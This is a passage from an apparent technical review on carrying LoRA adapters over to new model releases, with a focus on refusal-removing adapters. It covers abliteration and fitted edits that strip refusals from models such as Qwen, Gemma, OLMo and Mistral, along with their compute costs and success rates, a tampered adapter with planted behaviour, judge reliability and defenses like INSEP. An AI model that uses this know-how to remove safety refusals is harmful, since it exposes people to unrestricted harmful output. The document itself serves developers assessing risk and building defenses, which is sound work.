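*Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025) compared sets of five similarly fine-tuned models and found that randomness in the fine-tuning procedure alone made their harmfulness scores vary. An evaluator therefore can't use one model's baseline for another, even if both were fine-tuned the same way. The paper also warns against relying on refusal counts, because a model that refuses most requests can still give very harmful answers to the few it accepts.

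How well an old adapter works on a fine-tune may depend on where the fine-tune learned to refuse. Arazzi and colleagues found that the weight changes produced by safety examples in different fields were almost unrelated, with an average cosine of 0.028. They conclude that no single correction can make every domain adapter safe. Chhabra and colleagues found one direction useful in fine-tunes for medicine, law and finance. The first study compared weight changes and the second examined an internal direction, and very different weight changes can strengthen the same direction. The refusals also came from different sources. All the fine-tunes that Chhabra and colleagues used descend from a chat model that already refused, while each adapter in the other study had to learn refusals from its own safety examples.

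If origin is what matters, an adapter made for an instruct model should remove the remaining refusals of that model's direct fine-tunes more reliably than those of a model post-trained separately from the base. The Tülu model's refusals partly overlap with those of Meta's instruct model, which fits this explanation.

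## Methods for re-targeting an adapter to a new model

Re-targeting can sometimes fix an adapter that won't load on a new model or works badly there. Researchers developed the published methods to keep ordinary task adapters working after the base model is upgraded. The original training data may not be available by then. A cloud company may host thousands of customers' adapters without having the data that trained them, and a phone may keep an adapter trained on its owner's habits long after deleting the record of those habits. Retraining on the original labeled data works reliably, so each method has to offer some other advantage, usually needing less data or less time.

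### Converting the adapter's matrices

An adapter's matrix A reads a layer's input vector, and B writes a correction to the layer's output. Both depend on the source model's internal coordinates, meaning which entries of its vectors came to stand for what during training. A conversion therefore needs a translation between the two models' coordinates. Suppose a square matrix M turns the source model's vector x for any text into the target model's vector Mx for the same text, and suppose for simplicity that it works for both inputs and outputs. The converted adapter is then

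B* = MB and A* = AM⁻¹

When applied to the target's vector Mx, A* gives AM⁻¹Mx = Ax, the same result A gave in the source model. B* then gives the old correction in the target's coordinates. For example, if vectors have two entries and gloominess is recorded in the first entry in the source model but the second in the target, M swaps the entries, and a row (1, 0) of A becomes (0, 1) in A*.

If M were perfect, the conversion would be exact and need no training data. But no perfect M exists for two models that learned different features, and M has no exact inverse if the models' widths differ.

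*LoRASuite* (Li, Meng and colleagues, 2025) uses the parameters of the old and new models to estimate how to translate an adapter from one to the other. It matches layers by centered kernel alignment, which measures how similarly two layers group the same inputs and so works across different widths. It pairs attention heads by cosine similarity, then briefly fine-tunes the adapter on the new model. On math tasks, its adapters beat fully retrained ones by an average of 1.4 points on MiniCPM models and 6.6 points on Qwen models, and the method cut computing time by 78%.

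Most of the improvement seems to come from the fine-tuning. Chen and colleagues point out that in LoRASuite's own Llama and Qwen tests, the converted adapters scored within a point of the new model with no adapter before fine-tuning. The conversion may still give fine-tuning a better start than a blank adapter would.

Chen and colleagues converted their film-tagging adapters with LoRASuite's mapping, then fine-tuned three starting adapters on up to 100 labeled films per user. On the upgrade from Phi-3.5-mini to Phi-4-mini, the mapping gave a worse starting point.

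| Adapter on Phi-4-mini | Film-tagging accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 26.3% |
| Converted by the LoRASuite mapping | 8.9% |
| Converted, then fine-tuned | 26.2% |
| Blank adapter, fine-tuned | 47.6% |
| General film-tagging adapter, fine-tuned | 57.7% |

They traced the failure mainly to one formula, which multiplies the adapter's update by the transpose of a weight matrix W, where only the inverse would cancel W out. Converting an adapter from a model to the same model should return the original update BA. With attention heads matched to themselves, the formula instead gives BA × WᵀW, which multiplies the update by 25 in a direction that W stretches by a factor of 5.

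When Chen and colleagues mapped one user's adapter from Phi-3.5-mini onto Phi-3.5-mini itself, the query, key and value updates grew by factors of 5 to 61, and accuracy for that user fell by 25.8 points. On the real upgrade, the update in the first layer grew 610-fold on average. When they replaced the transposes with pseudo-inverses (the closest thing to an inverse for a non-square matrix) and simplified the feed-forward step, the adapter mapped onto its own model almost perfectly. That variant isn't the published method, and mapping an adapter onto its own model is the easiest case.

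The Phi upgrade also had problems that a better formula wouldn't fix. Chen and colleagues estimated the translation from the embeddings of 28,701 tokens that both vocabularies contain, and the best fit still left an error of 49%. The new model has fewer attention heads, so the mapping dropped 8 of the 32 old heads in every layer, which removed about a quarter of the attention update's squared size.

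Chen and colleagues implemented the mapping from Li and colleagues' published equations, because the released code doesn't support this pair of models, and they had to supply a rule for the feed-forward layers. Their result is therefore good evidence that the published equations fail on this upgrade, but weaker evidence about Li and colleagues' code.

*Cross-LoRA* (Xia, Liao et al., 2025) is a method meant to convert adapters between different model families without data or training. It first applies singular value decomposition to a weight matrix in each model, writing it as W = UΣVᵀ. The columns of V are input directions, the columns of U are output directions, and Σ lists how strongly W connects each pair. The method keeps only the strongest pairs, 320 in some tests, and uses least squares to fit a matrix P that maps the source model's output directions U_s to the target's U_t. It does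 the same for the input directions, then uses the aligned directions to project the adapter's weight update into the target model. The process takes about 20 minutes on one ordinary graphics card.

The equations have a problem. The columns of U_s are independent of one another, so the least-squares fit is always exact, and the "aligned" directions are simply the target's own. The final formula then reduces to

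new update = U_tU_tᵀ (BA) V_tV_tᵀ

This keeps the part of the old update that lies along the target's strongest directions and discards the rest, without translating anything into the target's coordinates. As printed, it is also defined only if the two models' matrices have the same shape, although the method is meant for models of different sizes. A formula that did translate, U_tU_sᵀ (BA) V_sV_tᵀ, would match the source's strongest direction with the target's strongest, the next with the next, and so on. Two separately trained models have no obvious reason to rank the same features in the same order. (The code behind the experiments may differ from the printed equations.)

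Xia and colleagues also argue that the truncation loses almost nothing, because the 320 strongest directions hold over 99% of the squared norm of the base matrix W. But an adapter can read and write along directions that are weak in W, so the truncation may lose more of the adapter than that figure suggests. *DART* (2026), a paper on reusing adapters in video-generation models, cautions more generally that preserving an update's rank or energy through a conversion doesn't establish that its effect survives.

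The test results give little evidence that much of the adapter's effect survived conversion. Xia and colleagues compared four models on four question-answering tests, each with no adapter, with a converted adapter and with an adapter trained directly on the model. In 13 of the 16 comparisons, the converted adapter changed the model's no-adapter score by less than half a percent, and in four of those it left the score unchanged. Two comparisons, Llama-3.2-3B and Gemma-2-2B on the harder ARC science questions, account for about 80% of the total gain.

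The paper reports an average relative gain of 0.85% for converted adapters and 0.98% for trained ones, but its 16 published comparisons average 0.67% and 1.32%, a wider gap. The trained adapters improved these models so little that it is hard to tell from the tests whether a conversion worked. Xia and colleagues also tried simply resizing an adapter from Qwen2.5-1.5B to fit Llama-3.2-3B. The resized adapter scored 83.2% on the easier ARC questions, compared with 83.3% for the full method. On the harder ones it scored 68.2%, compared with 70.7%, and did slightly worse than the model with no adapter.

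Both methods need a counterpart in the new model for every matrix they convert. Cross-LoRA looks up each adapted matrix by name in both models and skips it if either model lacks it. Most layers of the Qwen3.5 models use linear attention, so the old adapter's corrections to the query, key and value projections have no counterpart there. LoRASuite matches layers by similarity, which can handle a different number of layers but can't find a query projection in a layer that has none. Chen and colleagues consider LoRASuite's mapping inapplicable to both of their Qwen upgrades.

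The linear-attention layers also have projections, but these compute something different, so a correction made for the old model has no defined meaning there, and a better formula for M wouldn't help.

### Learning from the old model's answers

Knowledge distillation trains one model (the student) on the outputs of another (the teacher). For an upgrade, the teacher is the old model with the old adapter, and the student is the new model with a new adapter. Because the student learns from the teacher's outputs, the two models don't need to share internal coordinates. For example, if the teacher tags a film "comedy", the student can learn to give the same tag.

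The most common form of distillation compares the two models' probabilities for every possible next token, which is a problem when their vocabularies differ. If token 5,000 is "dog" in one vocabulary and a comma in the other, comparing its probabilities is meaningless. Distilling from finished answers avoids this because each model can split the text with its own tokenizer.

*Trans-LoRA* (Wang, Ghosh and colleagues, 2024) presents a method for cloud companies that are not allowed to keep their customers' data. When a customer first trains an adapter, the company also trains a filter, a second small adapter that learns to tell the customer's real inputs from artificial ones. The company then keeps five examples, which it can clean of private information, and deletes the rest. When a new model arrives, it writes artificial inputs modeled on the five examples, and the filter keeps those it classifies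 as real. The old model answers these inputs using its adapter, and the company trains a new adapter for the new model to reproduce the answers.

Wang and colleagues tested this on 27 reasoning tasks from BIG-Bench Hard and 57 knowledge tasks from MMLU, as well as on coding and math. The table gives average accuracy on BIG-Bench Hard and MMLU.

| Move | Tasks | Old model with adapter | New model, no adapter | New model, transferred adapter |
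|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B to Llama-2-13B | Reasoning | 43.3% | 37.9% | 43.4% |
| Gemma-2B to Gemma-7B | Reasoning | 31.8% | 37.8% | 43.6% |
| Llama-2-7B to Gemma-7B | Reasoning | 43.3% | 37.8% | 45.4% |
| Llama-2-7B to Llama-2-13B | Knowledge | 45.9% | 53.7% | 55.1% |
| Gemma-2B to Gemma-7B | Knowledge | 42.3% | 60.5% | 61.2% |
| Llama-2-7B to Gemma-7B | Knowledge | 45.9% | 60.5% | 61.1% |

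The reasoning results are good evidence of transfer, because the new model gained 5 to 8 points and matched or beat its teacher, even across model families. On the knowledge tasks, the new model was already much better than its teacher, and the transferred adapter added only about a point. None of these comparisons include an adapter trained on the new model with the customer's real data, so the paper's claim of "lossless" transfer means no worse than the old model, which is a weaker claim than matching retraining.

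The Llama models were chat versions and the Gemma models were base versions, so distillation transferred ordinary skills from a chat model to a base model of another family. Each transfer took about 10 hours on one graphics card.

Wang and colleagues found that the results depended heavily on the choice of inputs. Training on the five examples alone often left the new model worse than it was without an adapter, random web text transferred poorly, and artificial inputs were not enough without the filter. Chen and colleagues later adapted the filter to film tagging and found almost no benefit, with accuracy changing by 0.0 to 0.6 points across three upgrades. They had changed parts of the method, and assigning one of 15 fixed tags may leave less room for unsuitable inputs than open-ended reasoning does. The company has to train the filter while it still has the data, so this part of the method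 can't be used for an adapter whose maker didn't plan for upgrades.

Chen and colleagues' own system, Heirloom, runs on a phone and omits the filter. The phone's old model, with the owner's personal adapter, assigns each film description a probability for each of the 15 tags. The phone stores these probabilities, which take up under 4 kilobytes for 128 films. It then removes the old model from memory, because both models may not fit at once, and loads the new one. Starting from a general film-tagging adapter supplied by the phone's maker, it trains a new adapter to give the same probabilities.

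Training reduces the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the student's probabilities p_S are from the teacher's p_T:

KL = Σ p_T × ln(p_T / p_S)

The sum runs over tags, not tokens, so the teacher and student can have different vocabularies. Suppose the teacher gives a film 0.6 for "dark comedy", 0.3 for "violence" and 0.1 for everything else, while the student gives 0.4, 0.5 and 0.1. The divergence is 0.6 × ln 1.5 + 0.3 × ln 0.6 + 0.1 × ln 1, or about 0.09, and it falls to zero when the two agree. The probabilities also preserve information that a single tag would lose, such as the owner's second choice of "violence". Training on the top tag alone gave results 1.8 to 3.3 points worse.

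Chen and colleagues tested three kinds of descriptions for choosing the films: those the phone had kept after deleting the owner's tags, public ones, and ones the new model wrote. The table shows average accuracy over the 19 users.

| Upgrade | Old personal model | General adapter on new model | Retrained with labels | Heirloom, kept descriptions | Heirloom, public descriptions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
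| Qwen3-1.7B to Qwen3.5-2B | 54.3% | 38.9% | 56.7% | 56.2% | 53.8% |
| Qwen3-4B to Qwen3.5-4B | 58.9% | 46.7% | 61.2% | 59.5% | 58.0% |
| Phi-3.5-mini to Phi-4-mini | 57.0% | 43.3% | 57.2% | 56.7% | 55.1% |

With kept descriptions, Heirloom came within 1.7 points of retraining on all three upgrades where the old adapter could not be reused directly. The uncertainty is larger than that gap. For the Qwen3.5-4B upgrade, the 95% confidence interval runs from 3.8 points worse than retraining to 0.1 points better. On the Qwen3-4B refresh, where the old adapter loads, Heirloom scored 58.1%, 6.5 points higher than the copied adapter.

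The comparison with retraining makes the method look slightly better than it is. The old adapter had trained on the kept film descriptions, so the old model often reproduced the owner's original tags, and the new adapter was in effect learning from most of the deleted labels. With public descriptions, whose tags the old model had to infer, results were another 1.5 to 2.4 points lower.

To check that the gain came from the old adapter, Chen and colleagues used the old model with only the general adapter as the teacher. Accuracy was then 10 to 15 points lower than the old personal model's. On the Qwen3.5-4B and Phi upgrades, this was no better than not distilling.

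A student that copies its teacher also copies the teacher's mistakes. Heirloom turned fewer right answers into wrong ones than retraining did on two of the three upgrades, but retraining fixed more of the old model's errors. The difference is larger for free text. On the task of writing news headlines in the user's style, students trained on the old model's headlines scored 12.3 and 13.6 out of 100 for overlap with the user's own headlines on the two Qwen upgrades. Retraining on the user's real headlines scored 13.1 and 14.6. All of these scores are low because a good headline can use quite different words.

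Heirloom removes the need to keep the labels, but it isn't faster than retraining. On a OnePlus 15, the 4B upgrade took 38 minutes and used a fifth of the battery, while retraining with labels took about 10 minutes and used a twentieth.

Distillation teaches the new adapter only the behavior that the prompts bring out. The math adapter that Liu and colleagues tampered with mentioned Amazon in answers about OpenAI, and an adapter distilled from it using only math problems would probably lose that behavior. A matrix conversion carries over planted behavior along with useful behavior. Neither group tested this.

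### Giving retraining a head start

If the labeled data still exists, starting retraining from the old adapter can save time. Xu and colleagues start from the mixture described earlier, α times a compressed copy of the base model's update plus β times the old adapter. Because the best weights differ between tasks, they search for them with Bayesian optimization, which uses the results of past trials to choose the next one. The search tries 20 pairs of weights on 512 validation examples, whereas a grid of ten values for each weight would need 100 trials. Across six classification tasks and three simulated updates, the best β was always between 1.4 and 1.9 and the best α between 0.1 and 0.7.

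Retraining from a good starting point can wander away from it in the first few steps. Xu and colleagues therefore add a penalty for moving, so that early training minimizes

task loss + (λ/2) × (‖A − A₀‖² + ‖B − B₀‖²)

where A₀ and B₀ are the starting matrices and λ sets the strength of the pull. After a first stage with a strong pull, they cut λ to a tenth and let the adapter fit the task more freely. On MMLU, the penalty reduced the number of steps needed to reach a target accuracy from 847 to 625.

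In the paper's headline result, ReLoRA reached a set accuracy up to 8.9 times faster than training a new adapter from scratch. That figure comes from one task, MNLI, which tests whether a model can tell if one sentence follows from another, and it conflicts with another result in the paper. Reaching 91% accuracy from scratch took 255,328 seconds, or about 4,255 minutes, but the paper gives only 2,791 minutes for the complete from-scratch process on the same task, model and update. At least one of these times must have been measured in a way the paper doesn't explain.

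The totals across all six tasks are more reliable. ReLoRA took 5,437 minutes, including the search, and training from scratch took 12,628, so ReLoRA was 2.3 times faster. Ordinary fine-tuning that started from the unchanged old adapter was already 1.9 times faster than training from scratch, so most of the time saved comes from reusing the old adapter.

Accuracy follows the same pattern. After the OpenOrca update, Llama-3.1-8B averaged 88.8% with an adapter trained from scratch, 89.2% with training started from the old adapter and 89.9% with ReLoRA. The differences are small, and the paper gives no error margins.

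Chen and colleagues found that an old adapter was a worse starting point than the new model's general film-tagging adapter. On the Qwen3-4B refresh, starting from the old personal adapter lowered the results by 1.0 point for retraining and 5.1 points for Heirloom. On the Phi upgrade, starting from the matrices that still fit lowered them by 4.5 and 4.1 points. These findings are compatible with those of Xu and colleagues, who compared the old adapter with a blank one. After a modest update, an old adapter is probably a better starting point than a blank one, but it is a worse one than an adapter already trained on the new model for the same kind of task.

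Dinh and colleagues use an old adapter as a starting point to help the new model learn tasks that the adapter was never trained on. Their results therefore measure how much the adapter speeds up new learning, not how well its old skill carries over.

### Training an adapter to tolerate change

Someone who expects a model upgrade can prepare for it while training the adapter. The clearest success is Gu and colleagues' method of switching off parts of the feed-forward layers, because it worked on a real new release. For image-generation models, *LoRA-X* restricts an adapter during training to directions that can be matched in other models.

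Khan, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *CAR-LoRA*, train adapters to tolerate compression. Phones and other small devices often run models with their weights rounded to 8 or 4 bits, or with some rows, columns or layers removed. During training, CAR-LoRA repeatedly picks one kind of compression at random, applies it to the frozen base model and trains the adapter for a few steps against the damaged version. The adapter ends up minimizing its average loss over all the versions:

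average over compressions C of loss(C(W) + BA)

The random damage serves the same purpose as Gu and colleagues' switched-off feed-forward parts. It requires 20 passes through the training data, compared with 5 for ordinary adapters.

Compression can seriously hinder an ordinary adapter. In a preliminary test on Llama-3.1-8B, Khan and colleagues trained one adapter at full precision and then used it on compressed copies of the same model.

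| Test | Full precision | 8-bit | 4-bit | Adapter trained for 4-bit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQA (question answering) | 68.7% | 59.0% | 54.3% | 68.7% |
| GSM8K (math) | 38.9% | 21.9% | 16.3% | 38.5% |
| MATH (harder math) | 16.5% | 10.1% | 6.4% | 16.1% |

The description doesn't specify whether they also rounded the adapter's own matrices, which could account for part of the loss. Even so, an adapter that fails a transfer test on a 4-bit copy of a new release might still work at full precision.

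CAR-LoRA has much weaker support for its claim about future versions of a model than for its claim about compression. According to the abstract, an adapter trained on an older base model performs poorly on an updated one. But the method section adopts the view of the earlier direct-reuse study, *PORTLLM*, that adapters work on updated models without special training, so nothing in the training simulates an update. The paper's theoretical bound on the loss includes a term for the update and assumes that the term is small when the update is small. The tests of model evolution again use simulated updates of rank 64, on which ordinary adapters had already done well. An evaluator has better reason to expect Gu and colleagues' adapters to work on a real new release than CAR-LoRA's.

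These techniques work only for adapters trained with them from the start, so an ordinary adapter needs retraining to gain this tolerance.

### What each method needs

The table compares the requirements at the time of the upgrade, and the last row gives ordinary retraining for reference.

| Method | Old model | Data | Computing | Shared architecture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LoRASuite | its weights | small labeled set | short fine-tuning | matching layers and heads |
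| Cross-LoRA | its weights | none | about 20 minutes, one graphics card | matrices with the same names |
| Trans-LoRA | must run with its adapter | five examples and a filter trained earlier | about 10 hours, one graphics card | not needed |
| Heirloom | must run with its adapter | unlabeled inputs, or none | 38 minutes on a phone for a 4B model | not needed |
| ReLoRA | its weights | full labeled set | 43% of training from scratch | needed |
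| CAR-LoRA | not needed | none | none, but longer original training | needed |
| Retraining | not needed | full labeled set | full training run | not needed |

The methods that preserve the most across a change of architecture all train on the new model. Heirloom and Trans-LoRA use the old model's answers in place of the original labels, so they need a working copy of the old model. A user who has the adapter but can no longer get the checkpoint it was made for can't use either method. That user also can't convert the adapter's matrices, because both conversion methods need the old model's weights.

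None of the benchmarks in these studies measures refusals. They cover film tags, product ratings, headlines, math, code, general knowledge and text classification. Developers don't train new models to resist these tasks, and an upgrade often makes the model better at them, which helps the re-targeted adapter. Refusal training directly opposes a refusal-removing adapter, so scoring within a point or two of a retrained adapter on film tags doesn't predict how a refusal-removing one would fare. Xu and colleagues simulated every update by continued pretraining. They expect their method to extend to supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, the stages in which developers usually teach refusals, but didn't test it on either.

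A developer assessing a new release needs to judge how much these methods would add to what people can already do. Methods that train on the new model would add little risk, because they take skill and computing comparable to fine-tuning it without the old adapter, which Hossain and colleagues confirmed already undoes refusals.

A conversion method that worked without training would matter more, because users could convert one existing adapter for many models without training a new one for each. Cross-LoRA is meant to do this for language models, but in its own tests it mostly left the target model's scores unchanged.

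## Whether newer releases resist refusal removal

If an old adapter fails on a new release, that only delays people who can remove the new model's refusals from scratch. How much protection the failure gives therefore depends on whether newer models are harder to edit, as the developer of one removal method has reported.

### Five pairs of releases

Richard Young tested that report in *Is Abliteration Getting Harder?*. He paired an older release with a newer one in the Qwen, Gemma, OLMo and Mistral families, added a smaller Qwen pair, and edited all ten models from scratch. He searched for edits as LoRA adapters and merged the chosen ones into the weights.

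Young compared two classes of edit. A direction edit estimates one or a few refusal directions in the model and erases them from the weights. In a fitted edit, an optimizer changes the weights, without looking for a direction, until the model's internal outputs on harmful prompts resemble its outputs on harmless ones. Every search had the same nominal number of attempts and the same limit on measured damage. Young then gave each model 972 harmful prompts that he had not used in the search, and WildGuard, a classifier model, labeled each answer as a refusal or not.

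The table's middle columns give the newer release's refusal rate minus the older one's, in percentage points, so a positive number means more refusal remained on the newer model. The figures for direction edits are averages over three or four methods.

| Releases | Difference, unedited | Difference after direction edits | Difference after fitted edit | Newer release, unedited | Newer release, most effective edit |
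|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B to Qwen3.8-27B | +13.1 | +10.7 | +34.4 | 89.9% | 14.0% |
| Gemma-2-27B to Gemma-4-31B | +1.0 | +4.7 | −26.0 | 89.3% | 0.6% |
| OLMo-2-32B to Olmo-3.1-32B | +0.8 | +36.9 | −2.5 | 84.1% | 10.8% |
| Mistral-Small-2409 to Mistral-Small-3.2 | +17.9 | −1.2 | −0.7 | 73.6% | 4.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B to Qwen3.5-4B | +16.4 | +17.3 | +14.2 | 88.5% | 18.0% |

Refusal was not consistently harder to remove from newer releases. Direction edits left 37 points more refusal on the newer OLMo model than on the older one, but 1 point less on the newer Mistral model. The fitted edit left 34 points more on the newer of the two large Qwen models, but 26 points less on the newer Gemma model. In each of the four larger pairs, at least one method left no more refusal on the newer model than on the older one.

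The amount of refusal that remains matters more for portability than the difference between releases, because an attacker can try several edits and keep the best. On every newer release, the most effective edit cut refusals by about 70 points or more. With the most effective edit on each release, the OLMo gap shrinks from 37 points to 7, because the fitted edit worked on Olmo-3.1, where direction edits did poorly.

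These searches also take little compute. For a model of 22 to 32 billion parameters, the median search took 18 minutes for a direction edit and 81 minutes for a fitted one, on a single data-center graphics card. Young also scored edited models that other people had already published, and some did better. One version of Qwen3.8-27B refused 1.4% of the prompts, and one of Olmo-3.1-32B refused 0.7%, with average capability scores within a point of the originals. The percentages in the last column are therefore upper limits on how much refusal survives a competent effort.

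The differences between releases are much less certain than those levels. Young searched only once for each of the eight larger models. On the small Qwen pair he repeated every search, and the refusal rate changed by a median of 9.4 points and by as much as 25.2. In the repeat, the fitted edit's difference between the two small models fell from 14.2 points to zero. He allowed for that much variation in two ways, and only the OLMo increase after direction edits stood out in both. The fitted edit's result on Qwen3.8-27B looks especially fragile, because a public model built with the same method refused 26.4% of the prompts and Young's refused 40.4%.

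Some verdicts also depended on the source of the prompts. Of the 972 prompts, 772 came from four public collections, and Young compiled the other 200, which ask for malicious code. After direction edits, the newer Gemma refused 6.8 points less than the older one on the public prompts and 49.3 points more on the code prompts. The small increase in the table is the weighted average of these opposite results, (772 × −6.8 + 200 × 49.3) / 972, or +4.7.

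Even a solid difference wouldn't show that safety training had improved, because the paired models also differ in size, architecture and training data. The Gemma and OLMo models rescale each layer's output before passing it on, which restores part of an erased direction and makes direction edits less effective. Young corrected one direction edit for this, and refusals fell on all four models, but the refusal rate was still 57 points higher on the newer OLMo than on the older one. He took one answer per prompt, and he switched reasoning off, so the results don't cover models that reason before they answer.

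### Counting refusals and measuring damage

The automated tool Young used for his searches counts an answer as a refusal if one of a fixed set of phrases appears near the start. Averaged across the 42 edited models in his main comparison, its refusal rate was within half a point of WildGuard's. For individual models, the two differed by an average of 7 points, in either direction. Developers usually test one model at a time, so they can't count on these errors canceling out.

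Searching the whole answer for refusal phrases gave a refusal rate 8.4 points higher than the judge, WildGuard, did. Edited models often add a disclaimer late in a long answer, which the search counts as a refusal and WildGuard counts as compliance. Editing makes such disagreements more common. Cohen's kappa between the two methods (1 is perfect agreement, 0 is the agreement expected by chance) fell from 0.73 on the unedited models to 0.39 on the edited ones.

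Two automatic judges agreed much better with each other, at 0.82, but both could still be wrong, and Young had no human labels for his answers. He cites an earlier comparison with human labels in which phrase matching reached a kappa of 0.37, WildGuard 0.61 and language models fine-tuned as judges about 0.81. Judges can also make the same mistakes. WildGuard comes from the same developer as the OLMo models, whose training data include prompts from WildGuard's training set. The OLMo increase after direction edits was 37 points with WildGuard and 32 with the other judge.

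Among the edited larger models' answers that WildGuard did not classify as refusals, a separate classifier rated 75% harmful. The rest may be evasive, wrong or useless.

A safety classifier can also mistake broken text for harmful text. Paul (2026), in *Spectral Geometry of LoRA Adapters Encodes Training Objective and Predicts Harmful Compliance*, made 38 adapters for Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct by several methods. Every adapter made by converting internal directions straight into adapter matrices reduced the model to repeating tokens. The classifier marked the repetition as unsafe, so these adapters counted as successful. An adapter that fits a target model badly could produce the same kind of text, so this error is a particular risk in transfer tests.

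The search tool's own measure of damage was no better a guide. It compares the edited and unedited models' probabilities for the first token of their answers to harmless prompts. Across 56 edited models, Young found almost no correlation (−0.03) between this measure and the change in average score on five tests of knowledge, math, instruction following and programming. Damage can appear after a normal first token, and a measure that covered whole answers had a stronger correlation (−0.48).

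Most edits changed capability scores only slightly. The average change for the 42 main models ranged from a loss of 4.2 points to a gain of 0.9. But the corrected direction edit on Gemma-4-31B lowered the model's scores by 21 points on average, and by 53 on one of the programming tests, even though it stayed within the tool's damage limit. Ruling out such a loss requires running the capability tests.

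### A sound portability test

A portability test needs the controls missing from the model cards for Llama 3.1, plus a fresh edit of the target model. This takes six runs with the same prompts, system prompt and judge. The table uses invented refusal rates to show how to read the results.

| Run | Refusal rate | What it establishes |
|---|---|---|
| Source model, unedited | 92% | the adapter had refusals to remove |
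| Source model with the adapter | 6% | the file and the loading code work |
| Target model, unedited | 90% | the target refuses to begin with |
| Target model with the old adapter | 40% | the combined effect of transfer and damage |
| Target model with a control change | 84% | how far damage alone lowers refusals |
| Target model with a fresh edit | 10% | what an attacker can reach without the old adapter |

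In this example, the old adapter lowers refusal by 50 points and a fresh edit lowers it by 80. The control lowers it by 6, so 44 to 50 points probably reflect real transfer, which is 55% to 63% of the fresh edit's effect. The developer should conclude that the old adapter partly works, but that blocking it would change little, because anyone who can make a fresh edit can remove more refusal.

The last row distinguishes an incompatible adapter from a model that resists refusal removal. If the old adapter leaves refusals at 88% and a fresh edit reduces them to 10%, the new model is merely different from the old one. If both leave refusals near 88%, the new model may resist removal, although one failed method is weak evidence for that. One of Young's direction edits left Gemma-4-31B refusing 90.1% of the prompts, slightly more than the unedited model, while the fitted edit reduced refusals to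 0.6%. He recommends trying at least one edit of each class, with two or more searches for each.

For the control change, a tester can use a random adapter of the same size or an ordinary adapter unrelated to refusals. The ordinary adapter also captures the loss of refusals that any fine-tuning may cause. Paul trained ten such adapters on approved answers, and the models complied with 11.2% of harmful requests on average. With eight adapters trained to weaken harmlessness, the average was 26.6%, a difference of 15.4 points. When OpenAI's GPT-4o judged the responses instead, the difference was 11.3 points.

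Testing with more prompts makes it possible to detect smaller transfer effects. With 100 prompts and a true refusal rate of 40%, chance moves the measured rate by up to about 10 points either way in 95% of samples. With 972 prompts, it moves the rate by up to about 3 points. A hundred prompts are enough to distinguish a working adapter from one that has no effect, but not to detect a 5-point loss in an adapter's effect. Prompts should also come from more than one source, as the Gemma pair showed.

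Young suggests checking the judges on the models under test by having people label, for each pair of releases, 100 answers on which the judges disagree and 50 on which they agree. If the true error rate were near 10%, the 100 disagreements would estimate it to within about 6 points. The 50 agreements would show whether the judges agree because they make the same mistake. Young did not run this check.

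The capability tests should cover both the old adapter and the fresh edit. An old adapter that removes as many refusals as a fresh one but lowers capability scores by 20 points has carried over badly. The tests should also check that the model still produces readable text.

Testing one adapter doesn't show how every adapter made for the source model will carry over, since trained adapters and stored direction edits may behave quite differently. A developer who finds that one old adapter fails can't assume the others will.

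### Making refusals harder to remove

Direction edits became much less effective across the OLMo pair, which raises the question of what developers could do deliberately to resist them. Labunets offers a possible explanation for the drop, based on experiments on a much smaller OLMo model. Young mentions this explanation as a possibility but did not measure whether it applies to his models.

One idea is that refusals are harder to remove when they open with different words. During refusal training, the loss on a refusal's first word pushes the model's final activations toward that word's vector in the output layer. If every refusal in the training data starts with "I", the changes accumulate along one direction. Varied openings spread the changes out, so erasing one direction removes less of them.

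Labunets measures the spread by stable rank, which is the sum of a matrix's squared singular values divided by the largest one. It equals 1 when everything lies along a single direction and rises as the strength is shared among more. For the matrix that records which word opens each refusal, it reduces to

stable rank = 1 / (share of refusals that use the most common opening)

The stable rank of the matrix of refusal openings is 1 if all 40 refusals begin with "I", and 8 if eight openings are used five times each. The model's internal activations show a far smaller spread than this matrix because the model mixes the signal with everything else it computes. In the released OLMo-2 1B instruct model, the stable rank of the refusal activations was about 1 to 3 for 60 prompts.

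Labunets tested the effect of varied openings by training copies of the model to refuse 40 harmless chemistry questions that it had previously answered. Each copy learned refusals with 1, 4, 8, 12 or 16 different opening words. He stopped training each copy as soon as it refused at least 60% of the questions, so that all of them started from a similar refusal rate, and then erased the refusal direction he had estimated for that copy. Copies that had learned more openings had refusal activations with a higher stable rank, and the erasure removed fewer of their refusals.

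Matching the starting rates makes the comparison fair, but it covers only one 1-billion-parameter model, English text, 40 questions and an attack that erases one direction. Labunets estimated and erased the direction on the same prompts, which favors the attacker, so the copies might look more resistant on new prompts. He did not test erasing several directions or using a fitted edit, either of which might undo the benefit. He considers varied refusals unlikely to be a complete defense.

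Varied training data may also not produce varied refusals. In another experiment, the reference answers in the training data opened in many different ways, but the model's own refusals to the same prompts opened in far fewer. A developer who trains on varied refusals should therefore count the different openings in the model's own refusals.

Brugere, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *INSEP*, from J.P. Morgan, attack the problem at an earlier step, when the attacker estimates the refusal direction. Their method trains the model so that activations on harmful and harmless prompts overlap along that direction, which leaves the attacker with a poor estimate. They measure separability as

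(average on harmful prompts − average on harmless prompts)² / (variance on harmful prompts + variance on harmless prompts)

where every quantity refers to positions along the refusal direction. If the averages are 10 and 2 and each variance is 1, separability is 64 / 2 = 32. If training brings the averages to 5 and 4.8, it falls to 0.04 / 2 = 0.02. At each step the method picks the prompts that are easiest to tell apart and trains a low-rank adapter to bring them together. Further terms in the loss penalize the model if it stops refusing what it used to refuse or answers harmless prompts differently.

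The INSEP defense was tested on eight instruct models of 1 to 14 billion parameters, against four kinds of direction edit and one attack that starts the model's answer with an agreeable opening. A classifier scored the answers from 0 to 1 for harmful compliance. Averaged over all models and attacks, the score was 0.50 without a defense and 0.08 with INSEP. On Qwen2.5-7B, the score after the standard direction edit was 0.80 without INSEP and 0.05 with it. After edits by an automated tool that tunes its own edit, the score was 0.85 without INSEP and 0.17 with it. General knowledge scores on that model did not change.

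Brugere and colleagues also tested six rival defenses, using a combined score for harm, answer quality and knowledge. Each did worse than no defense on at least two of the eight models. Some had very low harm scores only because the model refused almost everything or wrote gibberish.

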